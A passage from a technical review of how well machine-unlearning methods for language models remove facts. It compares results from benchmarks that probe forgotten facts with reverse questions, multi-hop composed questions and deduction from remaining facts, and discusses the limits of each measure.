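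Training on the SUITE corpus reduced the share of facts revealed by reverse questions from 92 per cent to 0 for NPO and from 92 to 24 for PDU, but barely changed it for RMU. Peleg and colleagues also tried RMU at a higher learning rate. The resulting model still revealed 76 per cent of the facts in reverse, even though its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell to 23.5 per cent, no better than guessing.

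The reverse questions probably account for much of NPO's improvement, but the two corpora also differ in their retain sets. Peleg and colleagues removed several parts of the retain data in turn to see what each contributed, but they did not test the reverse questions this way.

A more serious problem is that all 25 reverse questions about a topic have the same answer. NPO could reach 0 per cent on the Challenger questions by training the model to avoid a single name, without making it forget the 25 facts.

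The shared answer also makes high scores less informative. NASA lost only two space shuttles in flight, so a model that knows about the Challenger disaster has a good chance of naming the shuttle that broke apart after 73 seconds, even if it doesn't remember that number. The scores before unlearning support this reading, since across the four topics the original Llama model revealed 71 per cent of the facts to direct questions and 91 per cent to reverse questions, the opposite of what the reversal curse would predict. Recognising a famous event from a detail is easier than recalling the detail. A correct reverse answer in SUITE is therefore good evidence that the model remembers the topic and weaker evidence that it remembers the particular fact. It still counts as a failure of unlearning, because the aim is to forget the whole topic.

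Reverse questions in the training data did not always help. In another experiment, the Llama model was trained to forget all four topics one after another, with reverse questions in the training data for each. When asked reverse questions, the NPO model then revealed nothing about three of the topics but 80 per cent of the facts about Salem. The average over the four topics, 20 per cent, obscures this failure. When the model was trained to forget all four at once, the figure for Salem was 92 per cent. Peleg and colleagues chose the training settings on the Challenger topic alone, but the same settings worked for Steve Jobs and Britney Spears, so that choice may not explain the poor result on Salem.

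Reverse questions also revealed more than altered versions of the direct questions. Peleg and colleagues translated the direct questions into French and Spanish, scrambled their word order and put them in role-play scenarios. In one of the clearest cases, a Ministral model trained with PDU to forget all four topics at once revealed 1 per cent of the facts in response to direct questions, 3 per cent in response to the altered ones and 59 per cent in response to reverse questions.

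### Facts with different answers

In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) avoid the problem of the single shared answer by testing many unrelated facts. They drew triples from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model turn them into direct, paraphrased, reverse and composed questions. The composed questions chain two or three facts. Each type comes both as an ordinary question and as a fill-in-the-blank sentence. The ordinary questions include 180 direct and 110 reverse ones. They used only direct questions for the unlearning.

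The forgetting score is one minus ROUGE-L recall, so it runs from 0 to 1 and higher scores mean more forgetting. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary questions.

| Method | Direct | Paraphrased | Reverse | Composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.112 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.235 | 0.279 | 0.236 | 0.155 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.209 | 0.406 |
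| DPO | 0.628 | 0.581 | 0.366 | 0.380 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.289 | 0.348 |
| WISE | 0.324 | 0.371 | 0.445 | 0.229 |
| In-context unlearning | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.679 | 0.950 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 |

With NPO, forgetting carried over almost fully to paraphrases but only slightly to reverse questions. The score rose by 0.56 on direct questions, 0.49 on paraphrases and 0.11 on reverse questions. NEDS, Dahal and colleagues' own method, extends NPO with training on neighbouring facts so that the model retains those facts. It scored perfectly on direct questions and 0.725 on reverse questions.

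Before unlearning, the Llama model answered all four types of question well, partly because Dahal and colleagues kept only questions that the models could already answer. With a random selection of facts, the reversal curse might already have prevented the model from answering the reverse questions.

WISE, a knowledge-editing method designed to change individual facts in a model, is the clear exception to the pattern. Here it blends the original weights with edited ones. Its forgetting score was higher on reverse questions (0.445) than on direct ones (0.324). Some of this may be general damage, since the model's score on facts it should have kept fell from 0.728 to 0.591. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, WISE follows the pattern, scoring 0.758 on direct questions and 0.697 on reverse ones.

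Mistral generally forgot more than Llama, but it too forgot less on reverse questions than on direct ones. NPO raised its score from 0.253 to 0.992 on direct questions and from 0.364 to 0.730 on reverse ones. Gradient ascent gave the most lopsided result, raising the direct score to 0.985 but slightly lowering the reverse score to 0.322. By this measure, the model had lost nearly all the direct answers but none of the reverse ones.

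Ambiguous reverse questions are a possible weakness of the benchmark. Dahal and colleagues chose Wikidata because its relations mostly have one right answer, and their example, the capital of a country, also has one right answer in reverse. But their other relations include the director of a film, the citizenship of a person and the city where an organisation has its headquarters. A director usually has several films, and a city has many organisations. They filtered out ambiguous questions, and the high accuracy before unlearning suggests that the filter worked reasonably well. If any ambiguity remained, a model that named another film by the same director would appear to have forgotten the fact. Ambiguity could therefore inflate WISE's reverse score, but it cannot explain why NPO's is so low.

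In-context unlearning only instructs the model to refuse and does not change its weights, yet the forgetting score was 1.000 on direct questions and 0.679 on reverse questions. A gap between the two directions can therefore arise from how readily the model refuses, even if what it has stored is the same.

A second measurement shows a much smaller gap. Under NPO, the average probability of the answer fell from 0.943 to 0.884 on direct questions and from 0.920 to 0.873 on reverse questions, which is nearly the same drop. This measure is questionable, however, because it also shows gradient ascent raising the probability of direct answers to 0.995, although that method works by lowering it.

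### From an attribute to a person

For private data, the reverse question is often the more important one. Someone who finds a medical record without a name on it already knows the illness and needs to ask whose record it is.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, study this in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They invented 60 people, each with 24 images (faces, fingerprints, documents and scenes) and written attributes. They fine-tuned models on 10,050 questions about these profiles and then tried to make the models forget five of the people. The tests include questions about a given person's attributes and questions where the model must identify the person from an attribute, record or image.

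One comparison uses only pairs of person and attribute for which the model could answer questions in both directions before unlearning. It used a version of MMUnlearner that changes only the weights on the language side of the model. The table shows the percentage of these pairs for which three sizes of Qwen3-VL still answered the questions after unlearning.

| Model | From person to attribute | From attribute to person |
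|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 16.67 | 66.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40.00 | 100.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.00 | 60.00 |

The number of pairs may be small, since the percentages would fit samples of only six, five and 25. If those are the sample sizes, the result for the 2B model is one correct answer against four. The full set of questions about the five forgotten people is more reliable. On the 2B model, the same method reduced correct answers to attribute questions from 98.6 to 40.0 per cent, and to identity questions from 68.2 to 40.9 per cent. The final scores are almost equal, but the model kept about 41 per cent of its original accuracy on attribute questions and 60 per cent on identity questions. The figures are 45 and 70 per cent for the 4B model, and 14 and 29 per cent for the 8B model. Models of every size kept more of their accuracy on identity questions, though the difference is smaller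 than the selected pairs suggest.

Some of the correct identity answers don't come from memory. Before any training on the five people, the Qwen models correctly answered between 14 and 27 per cent of the identity questions about them, presumably because some of the documents in the images show the person's name. The pattern was also reversed on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the same method left 42 per cent of attribute questions answerable but only 12 per cent of identity questions. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern can reverse, and conclude only that a model's failure to answer in one direction does not show that the link between person and attribute has gone.

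### Does a correct reverse answer mean the fact survived?

All these studies treat a correct answer to a reverse question as a sign that the model has not forgotten the fact.

1. The question gives Wyatt Ross and asks for his mother, without naming Camila Flores or offering a clue to her name.
2. The unlearned model reliably answers "Camila Flores".
3. It could not do this unless its weights held information that connects the two people in the right way.
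4. The information that Camila Flores is Wyatt's mother is also the information that Wyatt is her child.
5. So the weights still hold the target fact, and the model has not forgotten it.

Separate storage challenges the fourth premise. If Coda-Forno and colleagues are right, a model can lose the entry that leads from Camila to Wyatt and keep the one that leads from Wyatt to Camila. Such a model has lost the target fact under the working definition that Choi and colleagues adopt, where having a fact means predicting the object from the subject and the relation. The premise still holds if the concern is what people can learn from the model rather than how the model stores it. Someone who learns from the model that Wyatt's mother is Camila Flores can trivially conclude that Camila's child is Wyatt, and it makes no difference to Camila or Wyatt how many entries the model used. Separate storage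 therefore explains how a fact can survive unlearning in one direction, but the surviving fact can still do harm, and the model fails the standard of no recoverable information.

Suppose the training data stated the fact in both directions, but the forget set included only the sentence about Camila's child. An unlearned model that still names Wyatt's mother then meets the retraining standard, because a model retrained without the forget set would name her too. The information is still in the weights, so the argument's conclusion holds, but the fault lies with whoever chose the forget set, not with the unlearning method.

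SUITE and GONE are both open to this objection. They use real facts that the models learned in pretraining, very likely in both orders. Their results show that models trained to unlearn direct questions can often still answer the reverse ones, which is useful to anyone who wants the information removed. But neither compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the facts, so they can't show how a retrained model would have answered. Using invented people gives experimenters better control, because they decide which sentences the model learns and in which order. However, because of the reversal curse, a model that learned a fact in only one order may be unable to answer the reverse question even before unlearning.

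The third premise is weakest when the question makes the answer easy to guess, as with the shuttle that broke apart after 73 seconds and documents that show a name. The answer to a question about Wyatt Ross's mother would be harder to guess, unless the model has learned who his father is and whom his father married. In that case the correct answer comes from those facts, not from a reverse copy of the target.

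The small samples matter for the second premise. SUITE has 25 facts, so each is worth four percentage points, and they are not independent tests because they share an answer. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a difference between 4 facts and 23, and the gap recurs on other topics and models. GONE has more questions and more varied answers, but its 180 direct and 110 reverse questions cannot match one to one, so part of the gap could come from a different mix of facts. The study by Sun and colleagues may have too few selected pairs for a precise estimate.

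The argument is strongest when the question has one answer that nobody could guess, the model gives that answer repeatedly, and the forget set covers both directions. NPO's result on SUITE's Salem topic comes closest on the last condition, because the unlearning data included reverse questions and the model still answered most of them. However, those questions also share a single famous answer.

A model's failure to name Wyatt's mother does not show that it has forgotten her. The results of Calderon and colleagues suggest two further checks, offering the mother's name among several plausible alternatives and letting the model reason before it answers. Both recovered reverse answers that models had failed to give unaided, but they are less reliable after unlearning, because the model may also have learned to avoid the name.

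## Composed questions

A reverse question asks about the target fact in the opposite direction but involves no other fact, whereas a composed question involves at least one more. Choi and colleagues describe a composed question as a chain of facts in which the object of each is the subject of the next. The question names the first entity in the chain and asks for the last, without naming the entities in between. Researchers call each fact a hop, so a question that needs two facts is a two-hop question.

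### Passing through a fact and arriving at it

The target fact's position in the chain affects what the answer shows. In a pass-through question, the target fact is an intermediate step toward a different answer. An arrival question has the target fact as its last step, so its answer is the object the model should have forgotten.

"In what year was Camila Flores's child born?" is a pass-through question. A correct answer is only indirect evidence against the unlearning, because it never mentions Wyatt Ross. A wrong answer is ambiguous, because the model may have lost the link between Camila and Wyatt, lost Wyatt's year of birth, or kept both facts but failed to combine them. Asking directly when Wyatt Ross was born helps distinguish these cases. If the model no longer knows, the unlearning has damaged a fact it should have kept.

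"Who is the child of Xavier Ross's wife?" is an arrival question. A correct answer contains the forgotten name, so the unlearning has failed for practical purposes, however the model found the name. But the answer is weaker evidence of how the fact survived, since the model may have recalled Xavier's child directly, without using Camila. A wrong answer may only mean that the model doesn't know who Xavier's wife is.

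Arrival questions, which lead to the forgotten answer, don't have to be chains. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) includes one that asks for an author on leadership whose father is a civil engineer and whose books are in English. Each clue fits many people, but together they are meant to fit only one. Peleg and colleagues' indirect questions, which mention the disaster of January 1986 instead of the Challenger, are also arrival questions.

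Pass-through questions come from knowledge editing, where researchers change a fact in a model instead of deleting it. Wang and colleagues describe tests of editing as running forwards, from a changed fact to its consequences. For example, someone who edits the name of Tesla's CEO wants the model's answer about the CEO's birthplace to change too. In unlearning, researchers hope the model can no longer give the birthplace.

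### Unlearning one link of a chain

Choi and colleagues were the first to study composed questions in unlearning. They reused MQuAKE, a dataset that Zhong and colleagues built from Wikidata in 2023 to test editing. Each composed question in MQuAKE relies on two to four facts and comes with altered versions of some of them. Choi and colleagues discarded the altered versions and divided the original facts into a forget set and a retain set. They tested forgetting with every composed question that relied on a forget-set fact. These questions involve 2.3 facts on average, usually with one to be forgotten. That fact can be anywhere in the chain, so the test mixes pass-through and arrival questions, and the results don't separate them.

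The unlearning targeted 523 single facts, and the training included none of the composed questions. Gradient ascent, DPO and NPO all wrecked the models within one pass through the data unless the training also included retain-set facts, so the useful results come from the versions with retain training. The table scores NPO with retain training in two ways. The ranking score is the percentage of questions for which the correct answer is the model's top prediction. ROUGE scores the text the model generates.

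| Model and score | Stage | Forget set, single | Forget set, composed | Retain set, single | Retain set, composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ranking | before | 99.2 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| | after | 66.8 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE | before | 58.1 | 29.2 | 60.0 | 28.0 |
| | after | 51.2 | 29.1 | 74.0 | 34.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, ranking | before | 89.1 | 81.4 | 87.7 | 81.5 |
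| | after | 36.6 | 88.5 | 73.3 | 90.2 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, ROUGE | before | 80.4 | 52.6 | 81.2 | 53.8 |
| | after | 39.3 | 26.9 | 58.2 | 31.9 |

The main result is that unlearning lowered Llama's ranking score on single facts from 99.2 to 66.8 per cent, but only from 98.1 to 90.0 per cent on the composed questions that depend on those facts.

The single facts were therefore only partly forgotten, and a model that has two-thirds of them should still answer many composed questions. But if the facts are spread evenly over the questions, the surviving ones explain at most about 67 of the 90 percentage points. For the other 23, Llama would have given the right composed answer despite having lost a fact that the answer supposedly depends on. The averages can't confirm this, because they don't pair each composed question with its own single fact.

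The ranking score also seems generous. Before any unlearning, Llama scored 98.1 per cent on composed questions by ranking but only 29.2 by ROUGE, so ranking counts many answers as correct that Llama would not write. Unlearning also appears to have had an effect by ROUGE, but it is visible only in comparison with the retain set. Llama's ROUGE scores on the forget set barely changed, even for single facts, while its score for single facts in the retain set rose from 60.0 to 74.0, perhaps because the extra training taught it the expected style of answer. After unlearning, the forget set score is 31 per cent below the retain set score on single facts and 16 per cent below it on composed questions. The effect on composed questions is therefore smaller by either score, but the difference is less by ROUGE than by ranking.

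The retain set is needed to check whether a model has lost only what it was meant to forget. Phi's ROUGE score on composed forget-set questions fell by half, but its score on composed retain-set questions fell almost as far. Choi and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the size of the forget set. When Llama had to forget 10 per cent of the facts instead of 5, its ranking score fell from 90.0 to 79.6 per cent on composed forget-set questions and from 95.4 to 84.1 per cent on composed retain-set questions. They attribute the drop to general damage to the model.

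Their remedy, MUNCH, leaves the unlearned model as it is and adds a procedure around it:

1. GPT-4o splits the composed question into single ones, such as "Who is the head of government of the City of Sydney?" and "What is the occupation of that person?"
2. The original model, from before the unlearning, answers them in order.
3. The unlearned model calculates how improbable it finds each of those answers.
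4. If any answer is more improbable than a set threshold, the system replies "I don't know". Otherwise it gives the last answer in the sequence.

The idea is that unlearning makes forgotten answers improbable when the question is direct, so it should work again once a composed question is split into direct subquestions. Choi and colleagues choose the threshold by comparing how improbable forget-set answers and some retain-set answers are. To save computation, the system first checks each subquestion against a stored list of the forgotten facts.

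After NPO, MUNCH lowered Llama's ranking score on composed forget-set questions from 90.0 to 7.4 per cent, but it also lowered the score on the retain set from 95.4 to 86.2. Phi's retain-set score fell further, from 90.2 to 76.8.

MUNCH suppresses answers, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't erase anything from the weights. It keeps running the original model, which still contains every fact meant to be forgotten, and it also stores a written list of those facts. That might be acceptable to a company that controls access to its system and wants to stop certain answers, but it would be a poor response to someone who had asked for their data to be deleted.

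### Longer routes to a forgotten name

Shah and colleagues studied mainly arrival questions, using famous people from an earlier benchmark, RWKU, as the targets. They generated the questions from facts the model gave before unlearning. For Stephen King, a one-hop question asks who wrote *The Shining*, and a two-hop question asks who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. They drew 100 random questions of each length and tested 12 variants of unlearning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. ULD, one of the 12, trains a small assistant model on the forget set and subtracts its token scores from the main model's.

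| | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| Average of 12 methods | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 |
| ULD | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 |
| In-context unlearning | 14.7 | 19.2 | 28.5 |
| NPO | 16.2 | 22.9 | 30.7 |
| Task vectors | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |

The more hops a question had, the more often the unlearned model answered it correctly. Before unlearning, the pattern was the reverse, and three-hop questions were the hardest. The models kept 20 per cent of their original accuracy on one-hop questions, 28 per cent on two-hop questions and 40 per cent on three-hop questions. All 12 methods show this increase, and the averages for two other models, Phi-4-mini and Granite 3.2, rise in the same way.

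Replacing the intermediate entities with aliases raised the two-hop average by another 2.4 points, to 29.4 per cent. The increase was small, but it occurred for every method, while the original model's accuracy hardly changed.

Because the questions of each length are separate random samples, they may concern different facts. The three-hop set may also include a different kind of question. One of the examples asks for the author of the book whose protagonist is the winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel, and the answer is Stephen King. Another asks who is married to the author of the book about Jack Torrance, and the answer is King's wife, Tabitha. If the unlearning concentrated on King's own name, hers would survive more often, and part of the rise at three hops would not be due to length. This second difference doesn't affect the rise from one hop to two.

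Shah and colleagues also tried their test on MUSE's Harry Potter books, where gradient ascent had reduced the model's score to 0. By their count, the model still answered 20.5 per cent of two-hop questions and 26.4 per cent of three-hop ones. These figures are hard to interpret because the model's scores on retained knowledge seem inconsistent. It scored 0 on MUSE's questions about knowledge it should retain, but 84.3 per cent on Shah and colleagues' questions about retained relationships.

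### Two stages inside the model

To find out why longer questions still elicit unlearned answers, Shah and colleagues looked at where in the model the answer forms. They used Patchscopes, a tool that turns internal states into words. It takes the state that one layer produces for a question and inserts it into an unrelated prompt with a repeating pattern, such as "cat is cat, table is table". The model then completes the pattern with whatever entity the state represents. Repeating this for every layer shows roughly where the model arrives at each name.

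Stephen King's name appeared in the middle layers when the prompt was "The author of *The Shining* is". In the two-hop version, which mentions only Jack Torrance, *The Shining* appeared in layers 1 to 11 and Stephen King in layers 12 to 32. After unlearning, King's name almost never emerged from the direct question, but the model still completed both steps of the two-hop question. Shah and colleagues suggest that unlearning mostly disrupts the middle layers, where the model retrieves answers to direct questions, and misses the later layers it uses for longer ones.

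*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence for the two stages. The study used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" to test whether the model internally recalls Stevie Wonder, and whether stronger recall of him helps it use what it knows about his mother. The evidence was substantial for the first stage but only moderate, on average, for the second. For certain types of relation, the models went through both stages in more than 80 per cent of the prompts.

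That supports the account of how models handle such questions, but not the claim about how unlearning affects them. Shah and colleagues say in their abstract that the pathways explain the failures, but in the body of the paper they call this a "candidate explanation" and leave a quantitative test to others. They analysed one example, which they chose because unlearning had worked on the direct question and failed on the longer one. They recorded the layers where the names appeared, but did not alter those layers to see whether the answers changed. The model has 32 layers, so the range from 12 to 32 includes much of its middle, and the two routes may overlap considerably.

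Two of the paper's results fit the explanation poorly. In-context unlearning changes no weights, so it can't have damaged the middle layers, yet its accuracy rises from 14.7 per cent at one hop to 28.5 at three. A prompt telling the model to forget Stephen King may be easier to follow when the question mentions something close to him. The other result concerns two-hop questions that the model works through step by step. Once the model has written down *The Shining*, it only has to answer the direct question that unlearning is supposed to block, so accuracy should fall towards the one-hop average of 20.1 per cent, but it stayed at 26.9.

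### Six ways to combine facts

The composed questions so far have mostly linked facts in chains. The benchmark *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tests six structures, most of them borrowed from propositional logic.

| Structure | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical syllogism | $A \to B,\; B \to C \vdash A \to C$ | Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, which is in Europe. On which continent was he a citizen? |
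| Modus ponens | $A \to B,\; A \vdash B$ | All Quidditch Seekers must catch the Snitch, and Harry Potter is a Seeker. What is his task? |
| Leibniz's law | $x = y,\; A(x) \vdash A(y)$ | Richard Bachman is Stephen King. Who is Bachman's wife? |
| Conjunctive composition | $x \in A,\; x \in B \vdash x \in A \cap B$ | Hedwig and Pigwidgeon are both owls. What do they have in common? |
| Disjunctive syllogism | $A \lor B,\; \lnot A \vdash B$ | The Minister is Scrimgeour or Fudge, and it isn't Scrimgeour. Who is it? |
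| Modus tollens | $A \to B,\; \lnot B \vdash \lnot A$ | Every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic, and X doesn't. What follows? |

The first sentence of each example gives the facts behind the question. The question is meant to omit the forgotten fact, so that the model has to supply it. GPT-4o wrote the questions from pairs of facts in MQuAKE and the Harry Potter books, and other language models checked that each question could be split back into its facts and had a single answer.

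Models find composed questions harder to begin with. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 82.9 per cent of the single questions correctly before unlearning and 65.8 per cent of the composed ones. Qian and colleagues therefore measure what share of the original accuracy disappears:

$$\text{FQ} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

They call this forget quality, but it is unrelated to the TOFU metric of the same name. If accuracy falls from 80 to 20 per cent, the forget quality is 0.75, shown as 75 in the table below. A negative value means that accuracy rose. Two of the methods are new here. PALU flattens the model's highest token scores at the start of a sensitive answer, and AS shifts the model's attention away from the important words of the forget set. These are the results for Llama.

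| Method | Single | Hypothetical syllogism | Modus ponens | Leibniz's law | Conjunctive composition | Disjunctive syllogism | Modus tollens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 59.9 | 44.3 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vectors | 59.0 | 63.5 | 52.7 | 39.8 | 69.4 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | −26.0 | 76.0 | 80.6 | 78.6 | 14.6 |
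| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 81.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| AS | 5.8 | −16.3 | −54.8 | 61.5 | 72.5 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

Composed questions sometimes show less forgetting than single questions and sometimes more. As expected, NPO produces less forgetting on every composed structure than on single questions, but gradient ascent produces more on chains (82.8) than on single questions (72.0). Across the three models (the others are Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B) and six methods, chained questions show more forgetting than single ones in 8 of the 18 combinations.

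A model can fail a composed question because it has lost any one of the facts in the chain or because it has become worse at combining them. General damage therefore affects composed questions more than single ones, so more forgetting on composed questions doesn't necessarily mean deeper forgetting. The forget-quality formula corrects for the lower starting accuracy on composed questions but not for this greater sensitivity to damage. Choi and colleagues could detect such damage because they also asked composed questions unrelated to the forgotten facts. Qian and colleagues checked for it with BIG-Bench Hard, a general test of reasoning, and PALU halved Llama's performance on that test.

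Qian and colleagues stress that some structures resist unlearning much more than ordinary chains. With task vectors, for instance, Llama's forget quality was 63.5 on chains and 27.6 on modus tollens. But some of these questions may not require the forgotten fact. Their published example of modus tollens states that every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that X won't learn it. Someone who has never heard of Dumbledore can conclude that X is not one of his students. A question that lists the possible Ministers and rules out all but one has the same flaw. If many of the questions are like this, a low forget quality shows that the model can still reason, not whether it remembers the fact.

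The negative values support the same conclusion. After unlearning with AS, Llama's accuracy on modus ponens questions rose by more than half. Training a model to forget a fact is unlikely to teach it that fact, so something else must have changed, such as how the model phrases its answers or how often it gives a definite one.

Dahal and colleagues' results also depend on the model. With NPO, Llama forgot much less on composed questions than on direct ones, but Mistral-7B's forgetting score on composed questions was 0.998, almost the maximum. Mistral had much less to forget on those questions, because its score was already 0.582 before unlearning. The models still differ when forgetting is measured as a share of what each could answer originally. NPO removed 61 per cent of the direct answers and 33 per cent of the composed ones from Llama, and about 99 per cent of both from Mistral. This may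 simply reflect how much NPO removed from each model overall, since a method that removes nearly everything leaves no room for a gap between direct and composed questions.

### Shortcuts and guesses

A model may not have to combine the facts in a composed question to answer it, although the discussion above assumes that it does. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, use the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984, and then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But her name and "United States" appear together in many texts, so the model may connect them directly. It may also answer "United States" because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

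They built a test that blocks both shortcuts. They searched about 4.8 billion documents, a stand-in for the models' training data, and kept only questions whose starting entity and answer never appear in the same document. To catch guesses, they asked each question again without the entity, for example by writing only "the person", and dropped the question if the model still answered correctly. They then counted how often a model that knew both single facts also answered the composed question correctly without writing out the intermediate step.

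The success rate was about a third of that on a comparable set of questions without these precautions. The best of the 41 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had success rates of 8.4 and 7.6 per cent. Both succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but about 6 per cent of the time when it was a year. In an earlier dataset of composed questions about celebrities, 85 per cent allowed the first shortcut.

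Newer models may combine facts more reliably, but these date from 2024, the same generation as Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5, which Choi and colleagues used. If such models often answer composed questions through shortcuts, unlearning the single facts would leave many of the answers unchanged. That would produce the results Choi and colleagues found, including the 23 percentage points that surviving facts can't explain.

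How much a shortcut matters depends on the kind of question. If a model can answer a pass-through question by a shortcut, a correct answer doesn't show that unlearning failed. For example, the model may have learned that Tesla's CEO was born in Pretoria as a fact about Tesla, so it could still answer "Pretoria" after unlearning the CEO's name.

A correct answer to a composed question can be weak evidence that the model knows the intermediate fact, as one of Choi and colleagues' examples shows. The question asks for the continent of a country of origin connected with the French rugby club Castres Olympique. The original model named the United Kingdom as the country and answered "Europe". Choi and colleagues count the United Kingdom as a mistake for France, but the question is muddled, and the United Kingdom would be right if it is asking where the sport comes from. Both countries are in Europe,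 and a model that had forgotten the country could still guess the continent from the club's French name.

A model that answers an arrival question through a shortcut has still failed to forget the target, but the cause may be different. Texts about Jack Torrance usually mention Stephen King, so a model could store "Jack Torrance was created by Stephen King" as a single fact and answer without recalling *The Shining*. Yang and colleagues leave out combinations of this type, such as questions that go from a novel through its main character to the character's creator, because the two ends are likely to be directly associated. If the target is King, the failure may come from a gap in the forget set, which covered his books but not his characters. In that case, the rise from 20.1 to 27.0 per cent that Shah and colleagues report may have little to do with composition.

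Shortcuts also affect how to interpret wrong answers. A model that rarely uses a year to connect two facts will miss most questions that require it, regardless of what it has forgotten. As with reverse questions, a wrong answer is evidence of forgetting only if the model could answer the question before unlearning.

The best control for guessing is a model retrained without the forget set. Such a model usually still answers questions about the missing data. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, a retrained model that had never seen a fictitious author's book titles made up *The Drowned Cathedral* when asked about them. Guessing will almost never produce the right title, but it will often produce the right continent. The retrained model's score on composed questions would show how many correct answers to expect from luck and shortcuts alone.

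Letting the model write out its reasoning avoids part of the problem. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 7.6 to 92.8 per cent when it could do this. If an unlearned model writes that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross and that he was born in a certain year, the written steps show directly that it still has the target fact.

### Whether the composed answer should go

An arrival question is easy to judge because its answer is what the model was meant to forget. Pass-through questions are harder, and Choi and colleagues leave open how many hops unlearning should reach.

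Under the retraining standard, the answer depends on the training data. A model that never learned who Camila Flores's child is should fail a question about when that child was born, unless other facts reveal it. But if a document outside the forget set gives the year she had a child, without naming him, a retrained model would learn the year, so an unlearned model may keep it.

What a model should forget also depends on the purpose of the request. Choi and colleagues imagine Elon Musk asking for his personal information to be removed. The birthplace of Tesla's CEO is personal information about Musk even if the answer doesn't name him, so the model should forget it. If someone wants the model to forget only who runs Tesla, that reason for removing the birthplace doesn't apply. In Qian and colleagues' example, a model has forgotten Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent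 his country is in, which reveals a little about his nationality.

Whatever the request, the model should lose the connection but keep the facts on either side of it. It should still correctly answer questions about when Wyatt Ross was born, if they name him, and about which continent the United States is in. *FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes connected knowledge that should disappear from knowledge that only appears related. Its benchmark tests the first with 1,714 composed questions and the second with 4,671 questions that share an answer with a forgotten fact but are otherwise unrelated to it. A model that passes the composed questions by never outputting "Pretoria" again would fail the second set.

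Choi and colleagues warn that training a model to lose composed knowledge could be catastrophic, because almost any two facts are connected through enough hops. Current methods already do considerable damage to facts near the target. In Shah and colleagues' tests, accuracy on facts one step away, such as who the protagonist of *The Shining* is, fell from 98.9 to 61.7 per cent on average. Adding retain-set training to NPO raised accuracy on these facts from 47.1 to 65.3 per cent, but the model could also still answer slightly more two-hop questions, 24.8 per cent instead of 22.9.

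## Deducing a forgotten fact from the facts that remain

A composed question requires the model to link the facts, but a user can link them instead by asking for Camila Flores's husband and Wyatt Ross's father and noticing that both are Xavier Ross. This works even if the model has completely lost the target fact and can't combine any two facts, because it only has to answer two ordinary questions that unlearning wasn't meant to affect.

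Models that write out their reasoning before answering can recall two remaining facts and deduce the forgotten one from them in a single reply. *REDaCT* (2026), a paper on such models, describes the aim of unlearning as keeping forgotten information from being "revealed or indirectly reconstructed through reasoning traces".

### Deep unlearning

Wu and colleagues formally define this kind of leak. They treat a model's knowledge as a set $K$ of triples and add a set $R$ of rules that each derive a new triple from one or more others. The deductive closure $\Omega(K, R)$ is the smallest set containing $K$ to which the rules add nothing new. One computes it by applying the rules to $K$, adding the conclusions, and repeating until no new ones appear.

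Suppose a model knows ten facts. Six are the birth years and jobs of Camila, Wyatt and Xavier. The other four are:

- T, the target: (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross)
- M: (Wyatt Ross, mother, Camila Flores)
- H: (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross)
- F: (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross)

Suppose also that there are only two rules:

$$(Y, \text{mother}, X) \to (X, \text{child}, Y)$$

$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \land (Y, \text{father}, Z) \to (X, \text{child}, Y)$$

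The mother rule has a single premise and is a reversal. A model that still names Wyatt's mother may have kept the target fact or only a separate reverse copy. The difference doesn't matter here, because M counts as a fact of its own and T follows from it in one step.

Let $U$ be the set of facts that the model loses when a method tries to unlearn a target $k$. The method has deeply unlearned $k$ if $k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$, meaning nobody can deduce $k$ from the facts that remain. Wu and colleagues call the unlearning superficial if the model has lost $k$ but the remaining facts still imply it.

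A set of facts is a minimal deep unlearning set $U^*$ if forgetting all of them makes the target impossible to deduce, but keeping any one of them makes it deducible again. There can be several such sets. In the example, the model must forget T, M and either H or F, so the minimal sets are {T, M, H} and {T, M, F}.

Two scores compare what the model lost with these sets:

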